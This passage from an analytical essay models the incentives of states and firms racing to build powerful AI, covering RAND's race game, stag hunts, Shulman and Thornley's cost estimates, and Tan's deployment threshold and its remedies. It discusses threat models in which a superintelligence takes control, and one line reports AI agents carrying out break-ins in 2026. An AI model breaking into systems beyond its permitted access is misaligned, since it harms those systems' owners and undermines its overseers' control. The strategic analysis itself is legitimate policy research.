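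If humanity decided as a single builder, with no outsiders, it might still hold back. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a 2025 model by Growiec and Prettner in which futures range from explosive growth to extinction. For some parameter values, the model's single representative person would rather not develop transformative AI at all.

### Is a state's self-interest enough?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world will undersupply protection from existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Such protection is a public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Governments often pay for public goods such as clean air because markets do not. But protection from extinction benefits the whole planet, so even governments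 have too little reason to provide it. If Britain, with about 1 per cent of the world's people, paid for a measure that made everyone safer, it would bear the entire cost and receive roughly a hundredth of the benefit. Ord applies the same reasoning to creating risk, since a British government that looked only at harm to Britain would overlook 99 per cent of the damage from a dangerous policy.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a rich country should spend far more on prevention even if it ignores everyone else. They price a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine research, safer laboratories, steps to reduce nuclear risk and work on AI safety, at less than $400 billion over ten years. They then estimate the benefit to Americans alone:

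1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
2. They assume that the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, which makes $1.27 trillion.
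4. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7 per cent a year brings it down to $646 billion.

The benefit to Americans is therefore well above the cost. About four fifths of that benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations.

The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley say they have no room to defend the 0.1 points fully. They support the figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Even on their cautious assumptions, lowering the risk by about 0.06 points would be enough for the package to break even. The part for AI safety and governance costs at most $10 billion, so by the same arithmetic,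 which is not in their paper, it would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to break even.

Ord's argument is compatible with Shulman and Thornley's. Ord compares what a state would do for itself with what would be best for the world, while Shulman and Thornley compare what the United States does now with what would be best for Americans, and conclude that it does far too little. They also accept that domestic benefits can justify only so much spending. By their cautious estimates, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but would be for a group of countries that shared the cost. If lives abroad counted the same as American ones, the benefit would be about 24 times larger, or roughly $15 trillion.

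The domestic argument is also stronger for large states. The package costs the same for any state, but Britain has only about a fifth as many people to protect as the United States. At the same value per life, Britain's benefit would be around $137 billion, much less than the cost. Britain, the country Ord uses as his example, would therefore have good reason to wait for someone else to pay.

A state can rely on other governments to buy vaccines, monitor for new diseases or fund AI safety research, but it must decide for itself whether to switch on a dangerous system it has built. A state with no rival therefore cannot free-ride on others when it makes that decision, although it may still give too little weight to losses abroad.

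Restraint may also cost far more than $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley's paper does not calculate a threshold for the United States, but its figures imply a rough one. At $7 million per life, a catastrophe that killed five ninths of Americans would cost the country about $1,280 trillion. If Americans stood to gain $100 trillion from the system, roughly three years of national output, the government should stop once the chance of catastrophe passed about 7 per cent. If the gain were $10 trillion, it should stop at about 0.8 per cent.

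These thresholds are only illustrations. Agencies estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid very small risks. Each American would face a roughly 4 per cent chance of dying (five ninths of 7 per cent), and people would probably demand proportionally more to accept a risk that large, which would lower the threshold. But the gain could also be larger, because AI might save lives. Medical discoveries that saved 10 million Americans would be worth $70 trillion at the same value per life, before counting any increase in output.

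A large state could therefore have ample selfish reason to spend heavily on safety and still rationally build a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing most of humanity.

### Do the people who decide bear the loss?

So far this section has treated the state as one person who feels all of its citizens' gains and losses. In practice, executives and political leaders make the decisions. One reason to expect them to be careful is that an uncontrolled AI would kill them too. On this view, the people who push AI forward receive much of the gain and bear much of the loss, so they already have good private reasons to avoid reckless development.

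The risk of extinction gives an executive a serious reason to hold back, because they would die too and could not enjoy the money. If an executive considers dying nine times as bad as success would be good, they should stop once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. Some governments might accept a higher chance.

But the executive's gain is likely to be unusually large, and facing the same loss doesn't align people's interests when their gains are so unequal. A citizen who has just as much to lose but would gain only a tenth as much from success should want to stop at a risk of about 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the executive would go ahead but the citizen would object, even though both would die in a catastrophe.

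The gap is wider for a company as a whole. A firm with 8,000 employees employs about a millionth of the world's population. If it captured 1 per cent of a new system's benefits, that share would be 10,000 times its share of the deaths in a human extinction. Its shareholders also cannot lose more than their investment, so extinction would cost them no more money than an ordinary bankruptcy. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, firms and states capture much of the gain from frontier technologies while bearing only a fraction of the potential loss.

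The view that developers already bear the loss is harder to defend for bounded accidents. An executive is unlikely to be a patient in the hospital where a model fails, and a president has guards, doctors and a secure place to go. The people who approved the system may lose very little unless courts or voters punish them.

Political leaders have other reasons to neglect safety. A minister who prevents a catastrophe has no visible event to take credit for, while one who responds to a crisis appears on television. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that politics therefore favours rescue over prevention. Shulman and Thornley add that few people gain personally from working for a safer world, since those who do bear much of the burden and share the benefit with everyone.

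Fear of blame can sometimes make leaders more cautious. If a system that a minister approved causes deaths, the victims' families know whom to blame, but patients who die because the minister delayed a system that would have found a cure never learn what they missed. Leaders may then be more cautious than their citizens would want about accidents that voters can easily imagine, and less cautious about a kind of accident that has never happened.

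### Misjudging the danger

A state's own losses hold it back only if it believes they are likely enough. In the example with r at 100 and h at 400, suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent but the government puts it at 15 per cent. The government builds because it expects to gain 25, but with the correct estimate it would expect to lose 25 and would stop out of self-interest.

Mistakes of this size are easy to make because there are no records of AI catastrophes to learn from. Long records make the risk of a house fire easy to price, and the Australian Treasury lecture puts it at about 1 in 300 a year. The lecture also describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. In the example with an outside loss of 3,600, both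 answers fall in the range where the builder goes ahead even though the world would be better off if it stopped. But the researchers were asked about AI's long-run effects, not a particular system, and Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small differences in wording. Such estimates could be too high or too low, and a government that overestimated the danger would give up benefits unnecessarily.

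Being at risk does not guarantee that people will be careful. *the precipice* (2020), a blog review of Ord's book, highlights his examples of scientists who were careless in assessing whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and of the Apollo programme, which took inadequate precautions against bringing lunar microbes back to Earth. In both cases, the people responsible were also at risk. Neither disaster happened, which is consistent with the risks having been tiny, but the examples count against relying on experts' instinct for self-preservation.

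If several states could build the system, the one that goes ahead is likely to be one that underestimates the danger, even if none of them worries about losing a race. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose ten governments would each refuse to build if they put the chance of catastrophe above 20 per cent. The true chance is 25 per cent, and their estimates average 25 per cent. Nine of them might refuse, but if the tenth estimates the chance at 15 per cent, it will still build the system.

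## Two states that could both build: how shared harm changes the game

A state that would not build a dangerous system if it were alone may still build one if it expects a rival to, because it now has to consider what it would lose by coming second. Holding back keeps the state safe from a rival's accident if the accident would harm only the rival, but if the harm would cross the border, the state may give up the advantage of being first and suffer the catastrophe anyway.

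### RAND's model of a race

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, imagine two identical countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop artificial general intelligence at a normal pace or to speed up by moving resources away from safety. Restraint in this model means going slowly and not stopping, because the model takes it for granted that exactly one of the two countries will succeed. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

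- A is what the country that succeeds first receives.
- B is what the other country receives, from adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a slow country beats a fast one, which is less than one half.
- c is the cost of the extra danger, which both countries bear if either of them speeds up.

For accidents alone, c can stand for the added chance of catastrophe multiplied by a country's own loss. Both countries bear this expected loss even if the slower one wins, because RAND assumes that any acceleration makes the world more dangerous.

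Two countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of winning, so each can expect (A + B)/2. A country that speeds up against a slow rival raises its chance from one half to 1 − x. That improvement is worth

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It goes slowly** | (A + B)/2 | (A + B)/2 − G − c |
| **It races** | (A + B)/2 + G − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

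If its rival goes slow, a country that races gains G but suffers c, so it races if G is greater than c. If its rival races, racing is always better by G, because the country suffers c either way (right-hand column). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than c, and a stag hunt if c is greater than G.

Restraint never becomes the dominant strategy, however large c is. If a country's rival has sped up, the country already faces the whole danger, and going slowly would only make it more likely to come second. Abraham and colleagues do describe a case in their appendix where mutual restraint is the only stable outcome, but it requires the slower country to be more likely to win, which they consider unrealistic.

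### If the harm stayed at home

Suppose we make a small change to the model, one the RAND report does not make, so that each country bears c only if it speeds up itself. Racing then brings a country G and a harm of c, whatever its rival does. The boundary is still at G = c, and above it the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Below it, each country always does better by going slowly, so the stag hunt becomes a harmony game.

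Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 30. Two states moving at the same pace each expect 60, and G is 0.25 × 80, or 20. In these tables, State 1's payoff comes first.

Purely local harm (β = 0):

| | State 2 goes slowly | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 goes slowly** | 60, 60 | 40, 50 |
| **State 1 races** | 50, 40 | 30, 30 |

Equally shared harm (β = 1), as in RAND's model:

| | State 2 goes slowly | State 2 races |
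|---|---|---|
| **State 1 goes slowly** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **State 1 races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The two tables differ only in what a slow state gets when its rival races, which is 40 if the harm is local and 10 if it is shared. If State 2 races, State 1 therefore prefers to stay slow in the first table, where it gets 40 instead of 30, and to race in the second, where it gets 30 instead of 10.

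The harm can also be partly shared, so that a slow state loses βc when its rival races. If both race, each loses only c, assuming the catastrophe can happen only once. Against a racing rival, a state that races therefore gains G but loses (1 − β)c more than if it stayed slow.

| Size of G | Game |
|---|---|
| More than c | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between (1 − β)c and c | Stag hunt |
| Less than (1 − β)c | Harmony game |

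In the example, a state facing a racing rival gets 40 − 30β if it goes slow and 30 if it races, so the two choices are equal when β is 1/3. If β is lower, both states hold back without any agreement, and if it is higher, each holds back only if it expects the other to. If c were 10 instead of 30, G would exceed c and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma at every value of β.

The spread of harm also affects how much the states must trust each other to go slowly. With β at 1/2, State 1 should go slowly if it thinks State 2 is more than one-third likely to do so. With β at 1, the threshold rises to two thirds. A state building alone has a selfish reason to avoid causing human extinction. When there is a rival, that reason is just as strong if the rival holds back, but in this model it disappears if the rival races.

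The two states may differ. Suppose State 2 can push most of the damage onto others and would lose only 10 in a catastrophe, while State 1 would lose 30. State 2 races whatever State 1 does. If State 1 is safe from State 2's accidents, it holds back and gets 40. If it would lose 30 in a catastrophe whether or not it raced, it races as well.

### Moving the harm abroad

These results keep the builder's own loss at c and add a loss for its rival. The game changes further if the total damage is fixed instead. If one state's racing causes total damage of 30 and G is still 20, that state's own loss is 30/(1 + β).

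| Spillover share (β) | Own loss always 30 | Total damage always 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmony game | Harmony game |
| 0.25 | Harmony game | Stag hunt |
| 0.75 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the right-hand column, the game becomes a stag hunt at a spillover share of 0.2 and a prisoner's dilemma at 0.5. Moving damage from the developing state to other countries can therefore make a race the only stable outcome. Adding damage abroad without reducing the developing state's own loss cannot do so in this model, because a state whose rival holds back still weighs the same gain against the same loss to itself.

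### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The stag hunt depends on the assumption in RAND's model that c is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

Suppose instead that each racer adds a separate risk. When both race, each country loses c from its own system and βc from its rival's. A country that races against a racing rival still gains G, but it now loses the full c by doing so, because it bears the rival's βc either way. Whatever the value of β, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if G exceeds c and a harmony game if it does not, so it is never a stag hunt.

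With equally shared harm and c at 30, this changes only one cell of the second table. When both race, each gets 60 − 30 − 30 = 0 instead of 30. State 1 gets 10 by going slowly against a racing rival, so it now goes slowly.

In intermediate cases, where harm is shared equally and the second racer adds some fraction of c to the danger, restraint is dominant if that fraction of c is more than G. In the example, this means a fraction above two thirds. Neither extreme is obviously right, and the size of the fraction probably matters more than whether the harm crosses a border.

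Extinction can happen only once, but a second state that builds can still make it more likely. If two systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent. A state that held back would lower the risk from 19 to 10 per cent, a cut of nine percentage points, compared with ten if no other state were building. The second system adds no risk only in special circumstances, for example if both laboratories use the same method with the same hidden flaw, or if the first system to succeed makes any other irrelevant.

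A race can also make each increase in risk look small. A government that believes its rival's project already carries a 10 per cent risk may weigh its gain against only the two percentage points that its own project would add. The rival can then reason in the same way from the new total of 12 per cent. Each government counts the added risk correctly, but together they could reach a level of risk that neither would have chosen on its own.

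In 2019, Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make it easier for competing companies to cooperate on safety. Two are relevant here: "shared downside", a worse result when both sides defect, and "low exposure", a smaller loss for the side that cooperates when the other does not. In the once-only case, a higher spillover share increases exposure and leaves the result of a mutual race unchanged, so it discourages restraint. In the additive case, it worsens exposure and the result of a mutual race by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out.

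### When only the winner's system matters

A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also describes a stag hunt, but with a different model. Restraint in this model means not building. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one side builds, it fails to control its system with probability p, and then both get D, for doom. Otherwise the builder gets W, for winning, and the other side gets L, for losing. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the probability of doom is still p. The model assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so the loser's system never does harm.

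A state whose rival holds back faces the same choice as a state with no rival, so the lone builder's threshold applies again. With |D| for the size of the loss from doom, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at

p = W / (W + |D|).

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post argues that an agreement is therefore feasible even by the estimates of AI company leaders Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more. But a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, and hopes to live to benefit, might value success almost as highly as they fear doom, and so might still want to build at a risk of 40 per cent.

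The payoff for losing, L, does not appear in the formula, so fear of defeat, however terrible, cannot turn the post's stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's model, a worse second place increases G and can produce a prisoner's dilemma. The models differ because restraint in the post means not building, so neither state can lose to the other if both hold back. In RAND's model restraint means building slowly, and one state can still lose when both do so.

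The post's model also allows for "deadlock", in which neither side would want a pause. If winning is worth 10, losing −2 and doom −90, both sides expect more from a race than from mutual restraint when the risk of doom is below about 4 per cent.

In a reply to a reader, the post's author accepts that the conclusion changes if the losing side's system could also cause doom. The game can then become a harmony game at higher levels of risk, and the level at which this happens depends on how dangerous the loser's system is. The table adds this possibility to the post's model, assuming that the two systems fail independently, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that doom is nine times worse than losing.

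| Chance that a loser's uncontrolled system causes doom | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 10% | Above 10% | Never, unless doom is certain |
| 25% | Below 10% | 10% to 44% | Above 44% |
| 50% | Below 10% | 10% to 22% | Above 22% |
| 100% | Below 10% | 10% to 11% | Above 11% |

For example, let winning be worth 10, defeat −10 and doom −90, and let each system have a 20 per cent chance of being uncontrollable. If a state holds back while its rival builds, it faces a 20 per cent chance of doom and an 80 per cent chance of defeat, for an expected payoff of −26. If it builds too, it has an even chance of winning the race. When only the winner's system can cause doom, its expected payoff from building is −18, so it builds. When either system can cause doom, the total risk rises to 36 per cent and the expected payoff from building falls to about −32,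 so it holds back.

So if we assume that the first superintelligence takes complete control, a state loses its main selfish reason to hold back when a rival will not, even though people often give that assumption as a reason to fear AI.

### Is AI an ordinary arms race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a side with more weapons than the other takes ten units from it. Each side does better by building, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so neither side has a reason to build even if the other does. In the third, a mixture of the first two, any building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the other side holds back, a side can expect to lose 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the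 other side builds, it can expect to lose 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. Each side therefore wants to copy the other, as in a stag hunt.

Grace does not calculate the exact boundaries between types of game, but they follow from the same payoffs. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, a stag hunt between 45 and 90 per cent, and a harmony game above that. The danger in Grace's game is shared equally and does not grow with a second builder. Restraint can still be dominant because building itself lowers the builder's payoff, and a builder that is almost certain to die has almost no chance of enjoying the prize. RAND's countries face no such penalty for speed, so they lack this reason to hold back.

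Grace compares building AI that would almost certainly cause disaster to eating sand. Hardly anyone eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain from it. If AI were that dangerous, good information might be enough to stop people from building it. Grace does not claim the risk is this high and admits the numbers are made up.

Grace used perhaps a better comparison in a 2023 article for Time, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint too and would be clumsier. Each extra runner strains the ice more, so this is closer to the additive case than Grace's earlier games are. Grace also lists things that could change the game, including how much the danger rises when more parties speed up.

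Grace gives another reason to hold back against a racing rival, because safety research may help both sides. In one of Grace's examples, a rival puts all its effort into speed. Uncontrolled AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half the value of one side's safety work passes to the other. The rival's opponent does best by working only on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because it can bring the likely winner halfway to full safety. Shared harm encourages restraint here, since a state that a rival's accident could not touch would have little selfish reason to make the rival's system safer.

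One objection is that companies and governments say they are racing and act as if they are. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) calls this a fair response, but maintains that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor. The behaviour of companies and governments is evidence that they believe racing benefits them, but they may be wrong. A state choosing its own policy still has to take a rival's mistaken beliefs as seriously as correct ones.

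### The "trust dilemma"

*The Manhattan Trap* defends the stag hunt by starting from the belief of advocates of racing that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other. It argues that a system able to defeat any great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it, if that state lost control. Such an advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. On these assumptions, the builder itself faces a high chance of a large loss.

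The paper adds two dangers besides accidents. Rivals might attack a project that threatened to make them defenceless, and the few people in charge of a working superintelligence could overthrow their own democracy. The risk of an overthrow makes winning less attractive even if it harms no other country. All three dangers support the paper's view that the game is a stag hunt.

This argument does not fully establish that the game is a stag hunt, because a decisive military advantage also makes the prize larger and second place worse. In RAND's terms, this advantage raises both G and c, and which game the states are playing depends on which is greater. Abraham and colleagues point out that the costs and rewards may be linked. The argument is strongest for governments that care mainly about survival and much less about dominating others, which is how *The Manhattan Trap* assumes states behave.

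One of the paper's examples shows how such a state could still decide to race. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, so it builds, preferring a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 per cent chance. The game is still a stag hunt, but the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same.

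*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about trust elsewhere, arguing that the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint falls as mutual restraint becomes better relative to a mutual race, so imperfect inspections could be enough. In its payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If the row player's payoff is listed first, as is usual, the table is a harmony game and requires no trust. If the column player's payoff is listed first, the table matches the paper's description, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

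But the trust the states need depends on more than the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race. In the variant of RAND's model with a once-only catastrophe, that gap is 30 at every value of the spillover share, β, but the required confidence rises from zero when β is 1/3 or less to two thirds when β is 1. Inspectors would have to provide much more reassurance about a system that could harm everyone than about one that could harm only its builder.

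If the game is a stag hunt, it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that any change in payoffs or trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. For instance, inspections that only reassure each side that the other will hold back can make restraint rational in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

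### When states can respond to each other

Governments can change their pace of development over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. Artificial general intelligence may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. In one version, each country goes slowly until the other speeds up, after which both race permanently.

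This threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Take the earlier example with c at 10 and G at 20, and suppose the smaller returns are the same at either pace. Under RAND's formula, both countries keep going slowly if the chance that the technology arrives in any one round is below 50 per cent. Above that, a country that speeds up is too likely to win before its rival can react. This limit is the same whether the harm is local or equally shared, as long as the catastrophe can happen only once. If each racer adds a separate risk that both countries share equally, a mutual race is a harsher punishment and the limit rises to 67 per cent.

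A country can respond only to cheating it detects. If it would take a year to discover a secret project, the relevant figure is the chance that the technology arrives within that year, which is higher than the chance that it arrives within a month. RAND's smaller returns also affect restraint, which is easier to sustain if careful development produces useful products along the way and harder if speeding up brings quick profits.

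Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In Root's first game, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is each state's dominant strategy. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes competition worse. More rounds give a state more chances to reward restraint, but also to attack before its rival becomes too strong.

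Cooperation becomes possible in Root's series of games only when the last game adds cumulative risks, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology to more states. These risks build up as more systems appear, so they are closer to the additive case than to RAND's fixed harm. They give a state reason to hold back even when others do not, and to want fewer states to build.

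## Deployment and safety once a race is under way

Suppose two states have raced until either could switch on a powerful AI system within weeks. They can no longer choose a slower race, so each must decide whether to deploy now or let the other go first. Throughout the race, each has also had to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Both decisions depend on who would suffer in a catastrophe, but models of seemingly identical races give opposite results on whether the risk of a shared catastrophe makes competitors careful.

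### Deploying first or second

RAND's countries choose whether to race at all. Tan takes the rival's race as given and asks when a state will deploy. The first state to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and the first deployment ends the game. Five quantities determine the payoffs:

- V is the value of a working system, which changes as the technology develops.
- π is the chance that the system is safe, so 1 − π is the chance of catastrophe.
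- I is what the leader spends to deploy.
- S is the follower's share of V if the system works. Tan expects it to be close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.
- D is what each state loses in a catastrophe.

The leader can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state wants to go first once L is greater than F. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both formulas, so it cancels out when L equals F. What remains is the value of V at which a state deploys:

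V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

This threshold does not depend on D, a result Tan calls the "cancellation effect". A state that waits gives up the prize and still faces the same chance of catastrophe, from its rival's system instead of its own.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, S is 0 and D is 1,000. Each state then deploys once a working system is worth 12.5. If V is 100, the leader expects to lose 130 (80 − 200 − 10 = −130), but the follower expects to lose even more, 200.

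A state with no rival would get 0 by waiting, so it would deploy only if L were positive. This happens once V passes

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

which is 262.5 in the example. Between 12.5 and 262.5, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles, the top of the range rises to 512.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A greater danger therefore doesn't make either state deploy sooner, but it makes deployment a losing bet at more values of V.

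### When the follower bears only part of the harm

Tan assumes that both states lose the same amount. The model is easy to extend, though Tan does not do so, to a follower that loses only βD, where β is the spillover share. The follower's expected loss is then β(1 − π)D, and the threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − β)(1 − π)D] / [(1 − 2S)π].

| Spillover share (β) | A state with a rival deploys at | A state alone deploys at | Width of the suicide region |
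|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.5 | 262.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 | 125 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

If an accident harms only the state that builds the AI, a state with a rival is as cautious as it would be alone. As the harm spreads to other states, holding back protects a state less. The builder's own loss is 1,000 in every row, so the change comes entirely from what happens to a state that holds back.

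The result is similar if the total damage is fixed at 1,000 and part of it moves from the leader to the follower. When β is 0.5, the leader loses 667 and the follower 333, and the threshold is about 96. When β is 1, each loses 500, and the threshold is again 12.5. Only the difference between the two losses affects the choice between leading and following.

The follower could even lose more than the leader, for instance because the leader notices the accident first and protects itself. At a β of 1.05, the threshold in the example falls to zero, so a state would deploy even a worthless system to avoid being the one caught unprepared.

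### If the rival might not deploy

The cancellation assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as dangerous. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the popular version of this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will".

Tan compares the AI race with nuclear deterrence. The two cases differ in what the rival does when a state waits, not in how widely the harm spreads. A nuclear war could also devastate both sides, but in Tan's version of the standoff, a state that doesn't strike first survives because its rival doesn't strike either. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so D stays in the formula and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same numbers as before, the threshold for a strike would be 262.5.

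The assumption can also be partly true. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a state waits, and suppose that both get 0 if neither deploys. With S at 0 and equally shared harm, the threshold is

V = [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π.

This is the spillover formula with q in place of β. Tan's paper does not include this variant.

| Chance that the rival deploys (q) | Threshold if D is 1,000 | Threshold if D is 10,000 |
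|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

D cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival won't deploy, a tenfold increase in D raises the threshold sevenfold. A state that waits can also deploy later with better safeguards, which would raise these thresholds further.

Fear of defeat, by contrast, lowers the threshold for deployment. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but the formula gives it a payoff of 0 when the leader's system works, the same as if nobody had deployed. Suppose the follower's payoff from being dominated were −100 instead. With D at 1,000 and q at 90 per cent, the threshold falls from 37.5 to below zero, and the state deploys whatever its system is worth. With q at 50 per cent, the threshold falls only from 137.5 to 87.5. Any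 chance that the rival will deploy creates a suicide region. Without fear of defeat, though, the region narrows in proportion to that chance, from a width of 250 when the rival is certain to deploy to 125 when q is 50 per cent.

Tan also argues that a "warning shot", meaning a disaster too small to threaten humanity, would not slow the race, because it would only raise both states' estimates of D. But if each state is unsure what the other will do, a higher D makes waiting more attractive, and a frightened rival may also be less likely to deploy. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents' break-ins in 2026, although a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a decisive advantage.

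### Going first because the rival is less safe

A state may believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. If a catastrophe would harm both states equally, the state then has an extra motive to go first, because doing so reduces the danger it faces. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe.

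Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30 per cent chance. If D is 1,000, the premium is 100, ten times the cost of deployment. Even a difference of one percentage point would bring the threshold down to zero.

When harm is purely local, a state has no such motive, because a rival's carelessness would ruin only that rival. The table combines Tan's premium with the spillover share.

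| Spillover share (β) | Threshold if the rival's danger is also 20% | Threshold if the rival's danger is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262.5 | 262.5 |
| 0.5 | 137.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 12.5 | Below zero |

In this example, going first lowers the state's own expected loss from catastrophe when β is above two thirds, the danger of its own system divided by the danger of its rival's. Below that, the state's own system threatens it more than the rival's does, even though the rival's is more likely to fail.

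Both states can reason like this at once. If both systems carry a 30 per cent risk but each state puts its own at 20, each hurries to deploy first because it thinks its own system is safer. The world then faces a 30 per cent risk sooner than it needed to. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of AI company leaders, such as Elon Musk, who said he founded xAI to counter what he saw as his competitors' misaligned systems. The states or companies most worried about catastrophe may therefore race hardest, provided they are confident in their own engineers and expect the rival to deploy.

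### Making the leader pay, or share

A planner who cared equally about the two states would count D twice, and would deploy once V passed

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

This is 512.5 in the example, above the 262.5 at which a state with no rival would deploy. If states outside the race would lose another 8,000 in total and gain nothing from a working system, a planner acting for the whole world would wait until V reached 2,512.5.

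Tan's first remedy is to make the leader liable. Before deploying, the leader would put up collateral through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so the liability does not cancel out. If the liability is X and S is 0, the threshold becomes [I + (1 − π)X] / π, which reaches the planner's threshold when X equals 2D, or 2,000 in the example.

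That algebra is right, but Tan is wrong that a liability of 2D eliminates the suicide region. At a V of 512.5, the liable leader expects 410 − 600 − 10 = −200, the same as the follower, so it is willing to deploy at a loss. Its break-even point has risen to 762.5 because it now bears the liability as well as D. The suicide region is still 250 wide, as it would be for any X. A liability of 2D does make the states wait until deployment benefits them jointly, if the forfeited money counts as a transfer rather than a loss.

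The formula also doesn't quite match the scheme. Tan says a state forfeits its collateral for deploying without a certificate whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the formula the state loses it only if there is a catastrophe. If forfeiture is certain, collateral of 2(1 − π)D is enough to reach the planner's threshold, which is 400 in the example instead of 2,000.

Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller liability still helps, since setting X at 100 triples the threshold to 37.5. Tan expects the scheme to work best for severe accidents that people survive. The scheme also needs an authority that can hold a powerful state's money.

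The second remedy is to share the prize, perhaps through a treaty that distributes the gains after a system succeeds. This raises S, so a state loses less by coming second.

| Follower's share of the prize (S) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 |
| 50% | Neither state ever wants to go first |

Sharing (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D] of the prize, or about 48.8 per cent here, would close the suicide region, because it brings the leader's break-even point to the planner's threshold of 512.5. But a promise to share only a quarter would achieve little, and a winner that dominated its rival in every field could break any promise.

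Tan also considers monitoring. If inspectors can show that the rival is years from a working system, a state can safely wait and improve its own. But if they report that the rival is about to deploy, a state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### How much safety a race leaves

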